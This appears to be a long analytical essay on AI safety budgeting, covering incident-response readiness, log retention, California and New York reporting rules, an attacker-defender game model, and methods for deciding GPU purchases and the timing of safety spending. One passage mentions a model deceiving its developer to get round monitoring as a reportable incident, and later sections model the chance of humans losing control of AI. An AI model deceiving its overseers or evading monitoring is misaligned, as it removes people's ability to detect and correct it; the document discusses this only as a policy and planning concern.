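*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the emergency actions open to an AI provider: cutting off a customer's access, isolating the servers that run the model, freezing fine-tuning (further training on new data), returning to an earlier version known to be safe, or restricting what its agents can do. Each action may be quick, but only if the company has already saved the earlier version and decided who may interrupt a paid service outside working hours. The company can test these arrangements by rehearsing them.

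Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, who ranked incident-response plans third for cost-effectiveness among the field's priorities. The ranking is based on judgement, not measured results, and some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services.

A promise to prepare is weaker evidence of readiness than a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 50% for its incident procedures, because the company said it would develop them but described few specific actions. The framework did commit the company to running exercises.

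### Logs

The European Commission considers it essential that AI providers track relevant information before an incident happens, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. By the time a provider learns of an incident, the signs that preceded it are often scattered or overwritten.

In 2023 hackers read email accounts at the US State Department and other organisations through a break-in at Microsoft. Dhavase (2025) explains in *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* that the department noticed the break-in because it had written an alert for a type of log available only with Microsoft's premium audit service. Its complaint led Microsoft to 21 more affected organisations and 503 affected accounts. The department had paid for a log that protected many others, and a government review board later urged cloud companies to stop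 charging extra for such logs.

Even the premium logs covered only the last 30 days, so investigators could trace the break-in to 15 May 2023 but couldn't rule out an earlier start, according to Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024). Microsoft also lacked logs showing how the hackers had obtained a crucial key, because of its own retention policies.

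How long to keep logs depends on how long intruders go unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that this averages 60 days, with the same chance of discovery every day. Logs kept for 30 days then reach back to the start of 39% of break-ins. Keeping them for 90 days raises the share to 78%, and keeping them for 180 days raises it to 95%. Each extra day of storage costs about the same but covers fewer additional break-ins than the day before.

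Investigating an AI agent requires detailed records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers store the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, with timestamps and anonymised user identifiers. They also recommend recording what each tool did and every change between model versions. The model's written reasoning can help explain a failure, though it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

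Some of these records are private, so keeping them poses a privacy risk as well as a storage cost. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. They suggest a similar policy for other developers, with longer storage for riskier uses such as agents that make purchases. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider normally stores nothing. This may make a full investigation impossible, so a developer that grants these terms widely is less prepared for incidents.

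### The legal minimum

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, allows 72 hours. New York's period can also start earlier, because it begins when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If staff reach that point at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due at 6 p.m. on Monday.

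Both states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

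California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death, bodily injury or harm on the law's catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer would need logs of its own internal systems to notice such deception.

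A developer can easily prepare the paperwork after an incident. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether internal use was involved, and it accepts reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Both states let a developer amend its report later, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation in 72 hours. But it needs someone on duty at the weekend who can read the logs and has the authority to notify the state.

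Federal law could change these duties. Either state may accept reporting under a federal rule instead, but only if the rule is substantially equivalent or stricter, so federal reporting is unlikely to give developers much more time.

### When readiness pays for itself

Most companies will want more than the legal minimum if incidents are expensive. The yearly saving from readiness is

saving = f × (days of response avoided) × (cost per day)

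where f is the expected number of incidents a year. Suppose, for illustration, that f is 0.5, that tooling cuts the response from 10 days to 2, and that each day costs $0.4 million. The saving is 0.5 × 8 × $0.4 million = $1.6 million a year. If readiness costs $1.2 million a year, the company gains $0.4 million on average.

The break-even rate is 1.2 / (8 × 0.4) = 0.375 incidents a year, or one every 32 months. At the expected rate of 0.5, readiness would break even if it saved six days per incident, or if each day cost only $0.3 million.

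The company's gain in any one year can be far from the average. If incidents arrive at random at a rate of 0.5 a year, 61% of years have none, and the company spends $1.2 million without using the tooling. In a year with one incident it gains $2 million, and in the 9% of years with two or more it gains at least $5.2 million.

### What an incident or a quiet year should change

A manager may want to cut the budget after a quiet year and double it after an incident. How far either event should move the estimate depends on how much evidence the company started with. A standard method treats the first estimate as if the company had already seen k₀ incidents in t₀ years. After k more incidents in t more years, the new estimate is

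f = (k₀ + k) / (t₀ + t)

| Evidence behind the first estimate of 0.5 | After a year with one incident | After a quiet year | Quiet time before f falls to 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 incident in 2 years | 0.67 | 0.33 | 8 months |
| 3 incidents in 6 years | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2 years |
| 10 incidents in 20 years | 0.52 | 0.48 | 6 years 8 months |

With only two years of evidence, one quiet year is enough to make the tooling look like a poor purchase. Few AI companies have much more evidence than that, and their systems change so quickly that old incidents may not be a good guide anyway.

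A quiet year may also mean that nobody noticed the incidents, so it is weaker evidence when a company's logs are poor. If the old logs would have revealed only half of the incidents, a quiet year should count as half a year of evidence. The estimate then falls to 1 / 2.5 = 0.40, still above break-even for tooling that would catch the incidents the old logs would miss.

A planner can gather evidence faster by counting incidents at other companies than by waiting. If five similar companies had two incidents between them in a year, the two-year estimate would become (1 + 2) / (2 + 5) = 0.43. Gekker and colleagues recommend a dedicated body for AI companies to share incidents and near misses. California will publish anonymised totals every year from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. These totals will miss most ordinary incidents because the legal definition is narrow, and a planner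 will need to know how many developers they cover to turn them into a rate.

### Signing a retainer early

Suppose $0.4 million of the $1.2 million is a retainer for an outside forensic firm, and the fee will rise 20% next year. A two-year contract at today's price would save $80,000 in the second year. The discount rate doesn't change which option is cheaper if the company pays the second fee a year from now either way.

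A company with six years' worth of evidence should sign for two years. Even after a quiet year, it would expect the tooling to save $1.37 million, more than the $1.28 million that readiness would cost at the higher fee, so it would still want the retainer.

With two years' worth of evidence, the company has a two-in-three chance of a quiet year, slightly above 61% because the incident rate is uncertain. After a quiet year, the tooling would save only $1.07 million a year, so the company would rather cancel. After a year with at least one incident, the estimated rate averages 0.83 and the saving is $2.67 million. Averaged over both outcomes, the company expects to gain $462,000 in the second year with a one-year contract and $400,000 with a two-year one. The fee would have to rise by 67% before the longer contract was better.

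These figures assume that a forensic firm will still be available next year. If a large incident could fill every firm's schedule, the longer contract also reserves a place in the queue.

If the log store costs $0.1 million a year and accounts for one of the eight days saved, it breaks even at 0.25 incidents a year, so it is worth keeping after the quiet year even if the retainer is cancelled. Keeping it also avoids a gap in the records that no later spending could fill.

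### An attacker who adapts

The example keeps the incident rate fixed, but attackers may give up if a defence makes their work less rewarding. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* includes this response by using a game in which one side commits first and the other sees the commitment before it acts. The defender chooses how fast it finds weaknesses before attackers do (the discovery rate, m) and how fast it ends a successful attack (the repair rate, μ). The attacker then decides how hard to search.

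The two sides race to find the same weakness. If the attacker searches at rate x, it wins with probability x / (x + m), and the compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker earns v for each unit of time the compromise lasts and pays k for each unit of search rate. Its best choice leads to

chance of compromise = 1 − √(mμ/θ), where θ = v/k

If m × μ is at least θ, searching isn't worthwhile for the attacker, who stays away. Discovery and repair both lower the chance of compromise, and repair also shortens any compromise that happens. The defender chooses the rates of discovery and repair to minimise its spending plus its expected loss, which is L for each unit of time the system stays compromised.

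In the paper's numerical example, both rates start at 1, θ is 4 and L is 8. The formulas give these plans at different prices for one extra unit of each rate.

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Best use of new money | Chance of compromise | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Neither | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 8 | Discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Both | 33% | 0.20 |
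| 1.5 | 1 | Repair only | 25% | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | Repair only, enough to stop attacks | 0% | 0 |

The defender should spend nothing extra if discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6. It should pay to stop attacks completely if discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25. At prices in between, it should usually buy some protection and accept that attacks will continue.

Repair matters most when attacks are cheap. The paper considers a case where discovery is priced at 0.6, repair is priced at 1.2, and the attacker's search cost falls to an eighth of its starting value. A defender that can buy both spends all the new money on repair and is compromised for 0.30 units of time on average, compared with 0.79 for a defender that can buy only discovery. Being able to buy repair lowers the total cost, including losses, from 6.57 to 4.10. At a quarter of the starting search cost, both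 defenders face a 58% chance of compromise, but the one that can also buy repair is compromised for 0.25 units of time on average instead of 0.58.

Simulated attacks matched the formulas closely, which supports the algebra but not the prices and losses used in it. Those are illustrative and not based on data from real attacks. The model also assumes that repairs work and that later updates don't undo them. To check this, the paper suggests retesting every past failure after each update, along with harmless requests that the system should still accept.

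For a safety buyer, the model's most important assumption is that losses grow with time. This is reasonable when someone is misusing a running service, because each extra day does more harm. It does not hold for stolen weights. A thief who needs 27 minutes to copy the weights, as in the earlier example, has done most of the damage before a two-day response ends. The model's argument for repair therefore supports spending on incident response for deployed services, but gives little support for relying on it to protect weights.

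Under the model, the earlier example seems to slightly understate the saving for hostile incidents. If attackers now win 80% of these races, cutting the response from 10 days to 2 would multiply the repair rate by five and, by the formula, lower their chance of winning to 55%. The incident rate would fall from 0.5 to about 0.35 a year, and the saving would rise from $1.6 million to about $1.7 million. Accidents don't respond to incentives, so if half the incidents are accidents, the extra saving would be half as large.

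## Testing the plan when the probabilities are not known

The incident rate of 0.5 a year was a judgement, and so were the two probabilities behind the GPU purchase, a 0.5 chance of stricter testing and a 0.4 chance that it would then cover internal models. Those two probabilities depend partly on politics. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, notes that planners may think it improper to second-guess future political decisions. *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury's guide to judging spending proposals, calls estimating probabilities "often challenging and subjective" and warns that real-options analysis can look more accurate than it is because it relies on such estimates.

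The team can test its purchase of 100,000 hours without knowing the probabilities. The tests below use the two-stage model's figures: a need of 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 GPU-hours, a price of $2.50 per hour now or $3.50 later in today's money, and no resale.

### How far the numbers can move

A switching value is the value of an input at which the decision changes. HM Treasury requires officials to calculate switching values for their preferred option. In its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a project with an estimated initial investment of £2 million stops being worthwhile if the investment reaches £2.58 million, 29% above the estimate.

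In the GPU example, the hours between 100,000 and 200,000 are worth buying now if the chance of stricter testing, multiplied by the late price, exceeds $2.50. At a late price of $3.50, the chance has to be above 71%. The table gives the switching prices for other probabilities, with the chance that stricter rules cover internal models held at 0.4.

| Chance of stricter testing | Late price above which 200,000 hours is best | Late price above which 400,000 hours is best |
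|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $8.33 | $20.83 |
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $12.50 |
| 0.7 | $3.57 | $8.93 |
| 0.9 | $2.78 | $6.94 |

Colleagues who put the chance anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 can therefore agree on the same order. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) formalizes this approach. The planner states a range of probabilities, finds each purchase's highest expected cost over that range, and picks the purchase for which it is lowest. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, buying 100,000 hours has an expected cost of at most $691,000, and buying 200,000 has one of at most $696,000. If the range extends to 0.8, the larger order is better, at $724,000 against $754,000.

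Whether to buy the first 100,000 hours early depends on prices instead. The team is certain to need them, so if late supply is reliable, it should buy early only if it expects the late price to average more than $2.50. If the late price will be $3.50 in the rising case and $2.00 in the falling case, the chance of the rising case has to be above one in three. If the two cases are equally likely, buying early saves $25,000 on average, compared with $100,000 when rents are sure to rise.

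Switching values can also help when a loss is hard to price. Suppose there is a 10% chance that no late hours are available. The larger order is better if each missing hour costs the team more than $18.50. If testing one model takes 20,000 hours, that equals a loss of $370,000 from delaying the test. A manager can probably judge that figure more easily than a cost per hour.

Changing one input at a time can make a plan look more robust than it is. A 0.6 chance of stricter testing doesn't change the answer on its own, and neither does a late price of $4.20, but the two together do, because 0.6 × $4.20 = $2.52.

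### Scarf's rule

Herbert Scarf published a rule in 1958 for a buyer who knows only the mean of the need, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the need spreads around the mean. In the example, μ is 190,000 hours and σ is about 114,000 hours. Many lists of scenarios have the same μ and σ. For each possible purchase, the buyer finds the list that gives the highest average cost, and then picks the purchase for which that cost is lowest.

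The main step is a limit on the average shortfall. *Robust knapsack ordering* gives it in the form

E[max(D − x, 0)] ≤ ½ × (√(σ² + (μ − x)²) + μ − x)

according to *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023). Multiplying this limit by the late price, adding the cost of the early purchase and minimising over x gives

x = μ + (σ/2) × (√(λ − 1) − 1/√(λ − 1))

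The buyer should buy something only if λ > 1 + (σ/μ)², which restates a condition in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018). With λ = 1.4, the formula gives a purchase of 190,000 − 0.474 × 114,000, or about 136,000 hours.

The example only just meets the condition, which requires λ to be above 1.357. The rule gives 129,000 hours at a late price of $3.40 and none at $3.38. It also still depends on the disputed probabilities, because the planner used them to calculate the mean and the standard deviation. If the chance of stricter testing is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the mean falls to 154,000 and the standard deviation to 98,000. λ must then be above 1.408, so the rule's answer drops from 136,000 hours to zero, while the two-stage answer stays at 100,000.

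The worst case that the rule guards against is also impossible here, because the team knows that it will need at least 100,000 hours. For a purchase of 136,000 hours, that worst case is a 29% chance of needing about 10,000 hours and a 71% chance of needing about 262,000. The team can instead buy the first 100,000 hours and apply the rule only to the uncertain part, which has a mean of 90,000 and the same standard deviation as the total need. The rule would then add more hours only if λ were above 2.59, so the answer is 100,000 hours in total.

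The rule is more useful when running short is very expensive. At λ = 20 it gives an order of about 424,000 hours, more than the largest scenario on the list. Das and colleagues show that Scarf's order is also the best order for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme needs are much more common than under a bell curve. In their simulations, this kind of order outperformed one based on an ordinary distribution once they mixed in even a small amount of heavy-tailed demand. A planner who suspects the worst scenario is missing from the list has a reason to use the rule.

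Cautious versions of the rule can mislead a safety team badly. Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025), in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem*, find that a more risk-averse vendor orders less when stock is expensive relative to its selling price. In one standard version, a vendor who ignores the best 10% of outcomes would order nothing at the example's prices. This makes sense for a newspaper seller, whose bad days have few customers, but a safety team's bad years are those with many tests to run, so caution should make it buy more. If the team considered only the worst half of its outcomes, it would buy 200,000 hours.

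### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what a decision cost and what the best decision would have cost, given what happened. A planner who uses minimax regret chooses the purchase whose largest possible regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities. Gan, for example, applies it to safety compute.

Each hour the team buys and doesn't need causes $2.50 of regret, and each hour it has to buy late causes $1.00. The largest regret is smallest when the two extremes are equal:

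2.50 × (x − 100,000) = 1.00 × (400,000 − x)

This gives x = 186,000 hours, with a largest regret of about $214,000.

The middle scenario doesn't appear in the equation. Zachary proves that for a single quantity and costs of the usual shape, two extreme scenarios always determine the minimax-regret answer. Dropping the 400,000-hour scenario lowers the answer to 129,000, and replacing that scenario with the 960,000-hour one for long tasks raises it to 346,000. The two-stage answer is 100,000 in all three cases, as long as the chance of stricter testing stays at 0.5. With minimax regret, the planner doesn't have to choose probabilities but still has to choose which extreme scenarios to include, and that choice is easier to overlook.

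The method can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a seller offers blocks of 100,000, 200,000 or 400,000 hours.

| Order | Regret if need is 100,000 | Regret if need is 200,000 | Regret if need is 400,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 200,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| 400,000 | $750,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $750,000 |

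The team picks 200,000 hours. If the seller withdraws the 400,000-hour block, the best possible result in the high-need scenario gets worse, so the largest regret from ordering 100,000 hours falls to $100,000. The team now picks 100,000 hours, even though it would not have bought the withdrawn block. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a contract can exploit this. Here, a seller who wants the larger order can get it by keeping the 400,000-hour block on offer.

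The British electricity system has used this method for years. In 2015 the system operator compared 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20, and Zachary calculates that minimax regret gave a purchase of 47.8 gigawatts. Two of the scenarios, both minor variants, determined that figure. Giving all 19 equal probability would have produced almost the same purchase, 48.0 gigawatts, because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced. The safety team's scenarios are not. A planner minimizing expected cost would choose 186,000 hours only if the chance of needing more than that were exactly 71%.

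| Method | What it uses | Hours to buy now | Expected cost with the planner's probabilities | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | Every scenario and its probability | 100,000 | $565,000 | $300,000 |
| Scarf's rule | Mean and standard deviation | 136,000 | $592,000 | $264,000 |
| Minimax regret | Smallest and largest need | 186,000 | $629,000 | $214,000 |

The minimax-regret plan costs $64,000 more on average than the two-stage plan and reduces the largest regret by $86,000. That might suit an organisation that would have trouble explaining a large overspend, but it isn't worth the extra money for one that can absorb the overspend. *Regret in the Newsvendor Model with Partial Information* (Perakis and Roels, 2008) describes a compromise that minimises regret using what the planner does know about demand, such as its mean or general shape. For this team I would stay at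 100,000 hours unless it thinks stricter testing is more than 70% likely or expects late supply to fail.

### A commitment that can change

A planner who distrusts the probabilities can also leave more of the decision until later. Britain buys its backup electricity capacity this way, with one auction four years before the capacity is due and another one year before. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2026) set a target of 39.4 gigawatts for delivery in 2029–30 and held back 1.0 gigawatt for a later auction. It also raised the target for 2026–27 by 0.5 gigawatts, to 6.3 gigawatts, to allow for technical considerations and suppliers expected not to deliver.

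A safety team can do the same with its GPU budget. It commits $250,000 now for 100,000 hours and keeps the rest in reserve, to release on fixed dates or after specific events. Suppose it reviews the plan in June, when it knows whether stricter testing is coming and an hour costs $3.00 in today's money. If the rules have become stricter, it buys another 100,000 hours at that price instead of $3.50. This lowers the expected cost of the whole plan from $565,000 to $540,000, so the review is worth doing if it costs less than $25,000.

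The team should write down in advance what it will look for and how it will respond, because people can easily find a reason to treat an event as an exception once it has happened.

| Event | Test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A law requires more testing | It takes effect within the contract year | Buy 100,000 more hours |
| Reserved capacity is selling out | Two of three usual providers can't start a contract within eight weeks | Buy 100,000 more hours while any are left |
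| Rents are falling | The same quote is lower two months in a row | Postpone new purchases for one month, then check again |
| The company cancels releases | Planned releases fall from five to three | Stop buying and sublet the idle hours |

The law triggers a purchase of only 100,000 hours because the chance that the rules will cover internal models is still only 0.4, too low to justify buying more. The test for scarce capacity uses waiting times because a team that waits until capacity has sold out can't buy any.

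The trigger for falling rents is the easiest to get wrong. Rents for the H100 and B200 dipped in early 2026 but recovered in April and May, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200 went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. A team that cancelled its purchase in early March because rents were falling, and bought six weeks later, would have paid more than double. The trigger should therefore only postpone a purchase, not cancel it. It should expire after a month unless someone renews it, and never apply to hours that the team needs soon. It should also name one index or one provider's quote, since different measures of the same rents can differ.

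Approval has to be quick too. At the pace of that spring's rise, the price would have gone up 66% during a four-week wait. The managers can avoid the wait by approving the second purchase now, with a maximum price. The shortfall cost is a natural maximum. If a missing hour costs the team $15, it should accept a delay rather than pay more than that.

A contract can also let the team revise its order. If the seller lets the team cancel the second 100,000 hours once the rules are known, for a fee of less than $1.00 an hour, ordering all 200,000 now becomes the better plan. *Before the Stack Hardens*, a working paper about public spending on AI infrastructure, similarly judges government commitments by whether the public can still audit, revise and leave them.

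### How these plans fail

A single bad forecast can cause errors throughout a plan. In October 2025, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported a prediction by the software company Cast AI that GPU prices would fall sharply in the coming quarters. Many people shared that view, and SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming that their GPUs would last six years. Suppose the safety team had used the same forecast to set its late price and to assume that GPUs would be easy to find. It would have bought nothing early. If rents then rose to $3.50, the team would spend $100,000 more than if it had bought 100,000 hours early. If there was also a 30% chance of finding no GPUs, with each missing hour costing $15, the mistake would cost $445,000 on average. The team can look for this problem by checking whether several parts of the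 budget use the same number from the same source. Changing that number everywhere it appears and counting how many decisions change shows how much the plan depends on it.

Another error is to combine a real discount rate with nominal prices. HM Treasury's rate of 3.5% is real, so officials have to remove general inflation from prices before they use it. Suppose a building's invoice price will rise 6% a year for five years, inflation is 3%, and the company's nominal discount rate is 8%. Discounted to today, the price in five years is (1.06/1.08)⁵ = 0.91 times the current price, so waiting is cheaper if the company is certain to need the building, but not until then. A planner who mistakenly uses the real rate of 4.85% gets 1.06 and builds too early. The error is hard to see in a spreadsheet but easy to test for, because the calculation should give the same answer with everything nominal as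 with everything real.

The decision to continue should also ignore money already spent. Suppose the team bought 200,000 hours, testing stayed light, and a manager suggests filling the idle 100,000 hours with extra tests because the company has paid for them. Because the team could sublet those hours, using them costs whatever a subtenant would pay, not the original $2.50 an hour. HM Treasury treats resources that an organisation already owns in the same way. When a review paper argues from the amount spent so far, someone should delete that figure and see whether the recommendation still holds.

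A review that never stops anything is harder to recognise, because each decision to continue can look sensible. Several reviews together give better evidence. If the team expected each quarterly review to have a one-in-four chance of changing the plan, there is only a 10% chance that eight in a row would change nothing. If that happens, the tests are probably too lenient or nobody is applying them.

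Incentives are one likely cause. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), the government's outside experts point out that NESO, the electricity system operator, would lose reputation in a blackout but doesn't pay for buying too much. They found no evidence that it had substantially exploited this. Still, NESO now adds a margin to its minimax-regret result (0.4 gigawatts for 2027–28), and the experts want the government to revisit the reliability standard and cost figures behind the calculation, which are more than ten years old. A safety team is in a similar position if it would take the blame for a missed test while another department pays for the GPUs. The review should include someone from that department and check the inputs as well as the answer.

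Finally, other departments may take the reserve, since it sits unspent for months while testing stays light and is an obvious target when another budget runs over. The accounts will then show the reserve shrinking on a date when no trigger fired. The loss matters most when testing becomes stricter, because the team cannot buy the hours it planned to buy late, just as if the market had sold out. The earlier 13% threshold for a supply failure therefore also applies to losing the reserve.

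HM Treasury advises departments to hold contingency money centrally instead of giving it to each project, since the government insures itself. This is sensible for an organisation with many projects, but the safety team then doesn't control the money. The team can ask for a written rule that nobody may move the reserve before the next review, and that the review must record what the team will do without it. If the managers refuse, the team should count the reserve as partly lost and commit to more hours at the start.

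## What published models say about early spending and rivals

The calculations so far describe one buyer whose orders affect nobody else. A few researchers have modelled the timing of safety spending for a whole AI lab or donor community. Most favour spending early, but partly for reasons that don't apply to a team renting GPUs. Other models add rivals, who can make waiting not worthwhile and buy up scarce supply.

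### A lab whose compute keeps growing

Gan models a lab during the 18 months in which its AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything. The lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. If the lab keeps those shares, the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI is 75% in the model.

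Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, and the monthly chance of catastrophe is proportional to e^(−S). Knowledge gained early therefore lowers the risk in every later month. Each month the stock grows by

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05))

where s is the share of compute in safety research. At 5%, one month of research removes 8.3% of all later risk. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

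Gan then lets the lab take compute from customers, as long as the customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months.

| How the lab uses the allowance | Share of compute in safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Evenly | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| In two stages | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
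| In twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

The last three plans cost customers the same, so starting high and tapering off is worth nearly seven percentage points.

Early spending is cheaper in Gan's model partly because Gan assumes that learning depends on the share of compute used for safety, not on the number of chips. A safety team with 5% of a much larger stock therefore learns no faster. By Gan's formulas, customers lose about 2.7 times as much when one percentage point of compute moves to safety after a year as when it moves at the start, because the same share is then four times as many chips running a better model. The inflation factor is therefore about 2.7 for a month's learning, but only about 0.7 for a single chip, because customers with four times as many chips lose less by giving one up.

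The assumption is reasonable if stronger models take more compute to study. Gan shows that if learning instead grows with the square root of the lab's compute, growing compute is no longer a reason to spend early. The other reasons remain, since knowledge gained early protects for longer and customers lose more from giving up compute once the models are better.

The lab in Gan's model gets more compute every month regardless of what it does. For a team renting GPUs while prices rise, the same money buys less compute each month. This is a separate reason to commit early, and the seven-point gain doesn't include it.

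The 75% risk is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many people would consider it far too high. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's timing advice doesn't depend on the level of risk, since the same method cuts a 25% risk to 14% and a 10% risk to about 5%. The productivity of safety research matters more, and nobody has measured it. Gan fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgement of how much a safety-first regime would help. Spending late could be better if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the period. That may not be far-fetched, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that current models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

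The extra compute could also come from capability research, which would give safety researchers more time but delay the benefits of better models. In Gan's calculations, this is the better choice once capability research takes up more than 64% of compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure also includes free users and internal use.

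### Committing before anyone knows what works

Gan also asks what a regulator loses by fixing a constant safety share before learning how safety research works. Gan uses minimax regret to choose one share across 13 versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also speed up capability, that share comes within 0.28 percentage points of the best constant share for each version.

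The loss is much larger when safety work does speed up capability, at 5.9 points in the main case. The lab then finishes sooner and customers lose less than planned, so a regulator who had known this would have spent the difference on more safety research. Learning whether safety work advances capability is therefore worth more in this model than learning how productive safety work is.

These results are reassuring about only one kind of ignorance. Gan tests only constant shares under uncertainty, so it is unclear whether a lab could fix a tapering plan in advance as safely. A fixed share can also be close to the best option and still leave a high risk. In one version, where the risk continues after the 18 months, the probability of catastrophe under the fixed share is 99%.

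### When research done later is worth more

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same kind of lab to ask when it should stop development for a while and study safety. The value of a month's pause is

m × A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the risk still ahead and w is the risk of running the current model while the lab waits. At the start, with the usual 5% safety share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. It falls as the lab uses up the risk ahead and its models become more dangerous to run, and after month 15.9 it is negative.

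A later pause can be better than an earlier one if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if early findings stop applying to later models. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in catastrophe probability, starting at once | Fall, starting in the best month |
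|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both changes happen together, and even then it gains three points. Test suites probably resemble the bottom row, because they go out of date and newer models can help write their replacements. They therefore suit late spending better than a shielded room, which still works when the next model arrives.

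A lab whose compute is growing loses much less by pausing than a GPU renter would. A lab that starts a year late has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. A renter whose prices doubled during the pause would pay more for the same job. One plan in the paper puts all compute into safety for a year, then 12.5% into development and the rest into safety. It cuts the probability of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's estimate, but customers get nothing until month 30.

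Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of something else. Under many assumptions, he finds it best to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A short pause would help little if a lab had to spend it recruiting evaluators and building a secure site, so this strategy is also a reason to buy capacity early when it has a long lead time.

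### How fast donors should spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends on research or on influence over the companies building AGI, and invests the rest. Spending more in one year brings diminishing returns, and influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. The user enters the probability of AGI arriving in each year, and the model computes the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well.

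Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% on some views. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. The 35% rate is for someone who thinks safety is hard and sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If they instead see a 50% chance by 2050, the rate falls to about 6.5%. In a later extension of the model, small changes in the probabilities of short and medium timelines had little effect on the best spending schedule.

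One reviewer called the model broadly right for a funder who controls the whole budget, but found errors large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a last-minute warning that AGI was near depended on whether the user counted money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook accepted this but replied that the main results were unaffected, partly because they assumed no spending after the warning. However, ruling out that spending leaves out one of the best reasons to save.

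Other readers doubted that there were enough good projects to absorb the money, or feared that lavish spending would damage the funders' reputation. Another found it strange that the heaviest spending came after the most likely date for AGI. The inputs are also old, and Cook planned to update them for shorter timelines and a smaller pool of money.

A separate model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, assigns value to any money donors have left once AGI exists, which gives them a reason to hold back. Donors in the model can change their spending only once a decade, so it can't help them choose between spending this year and next.

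Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates how much to spend but mostly leaves open when to spend it. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next 20 years and the spending works, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

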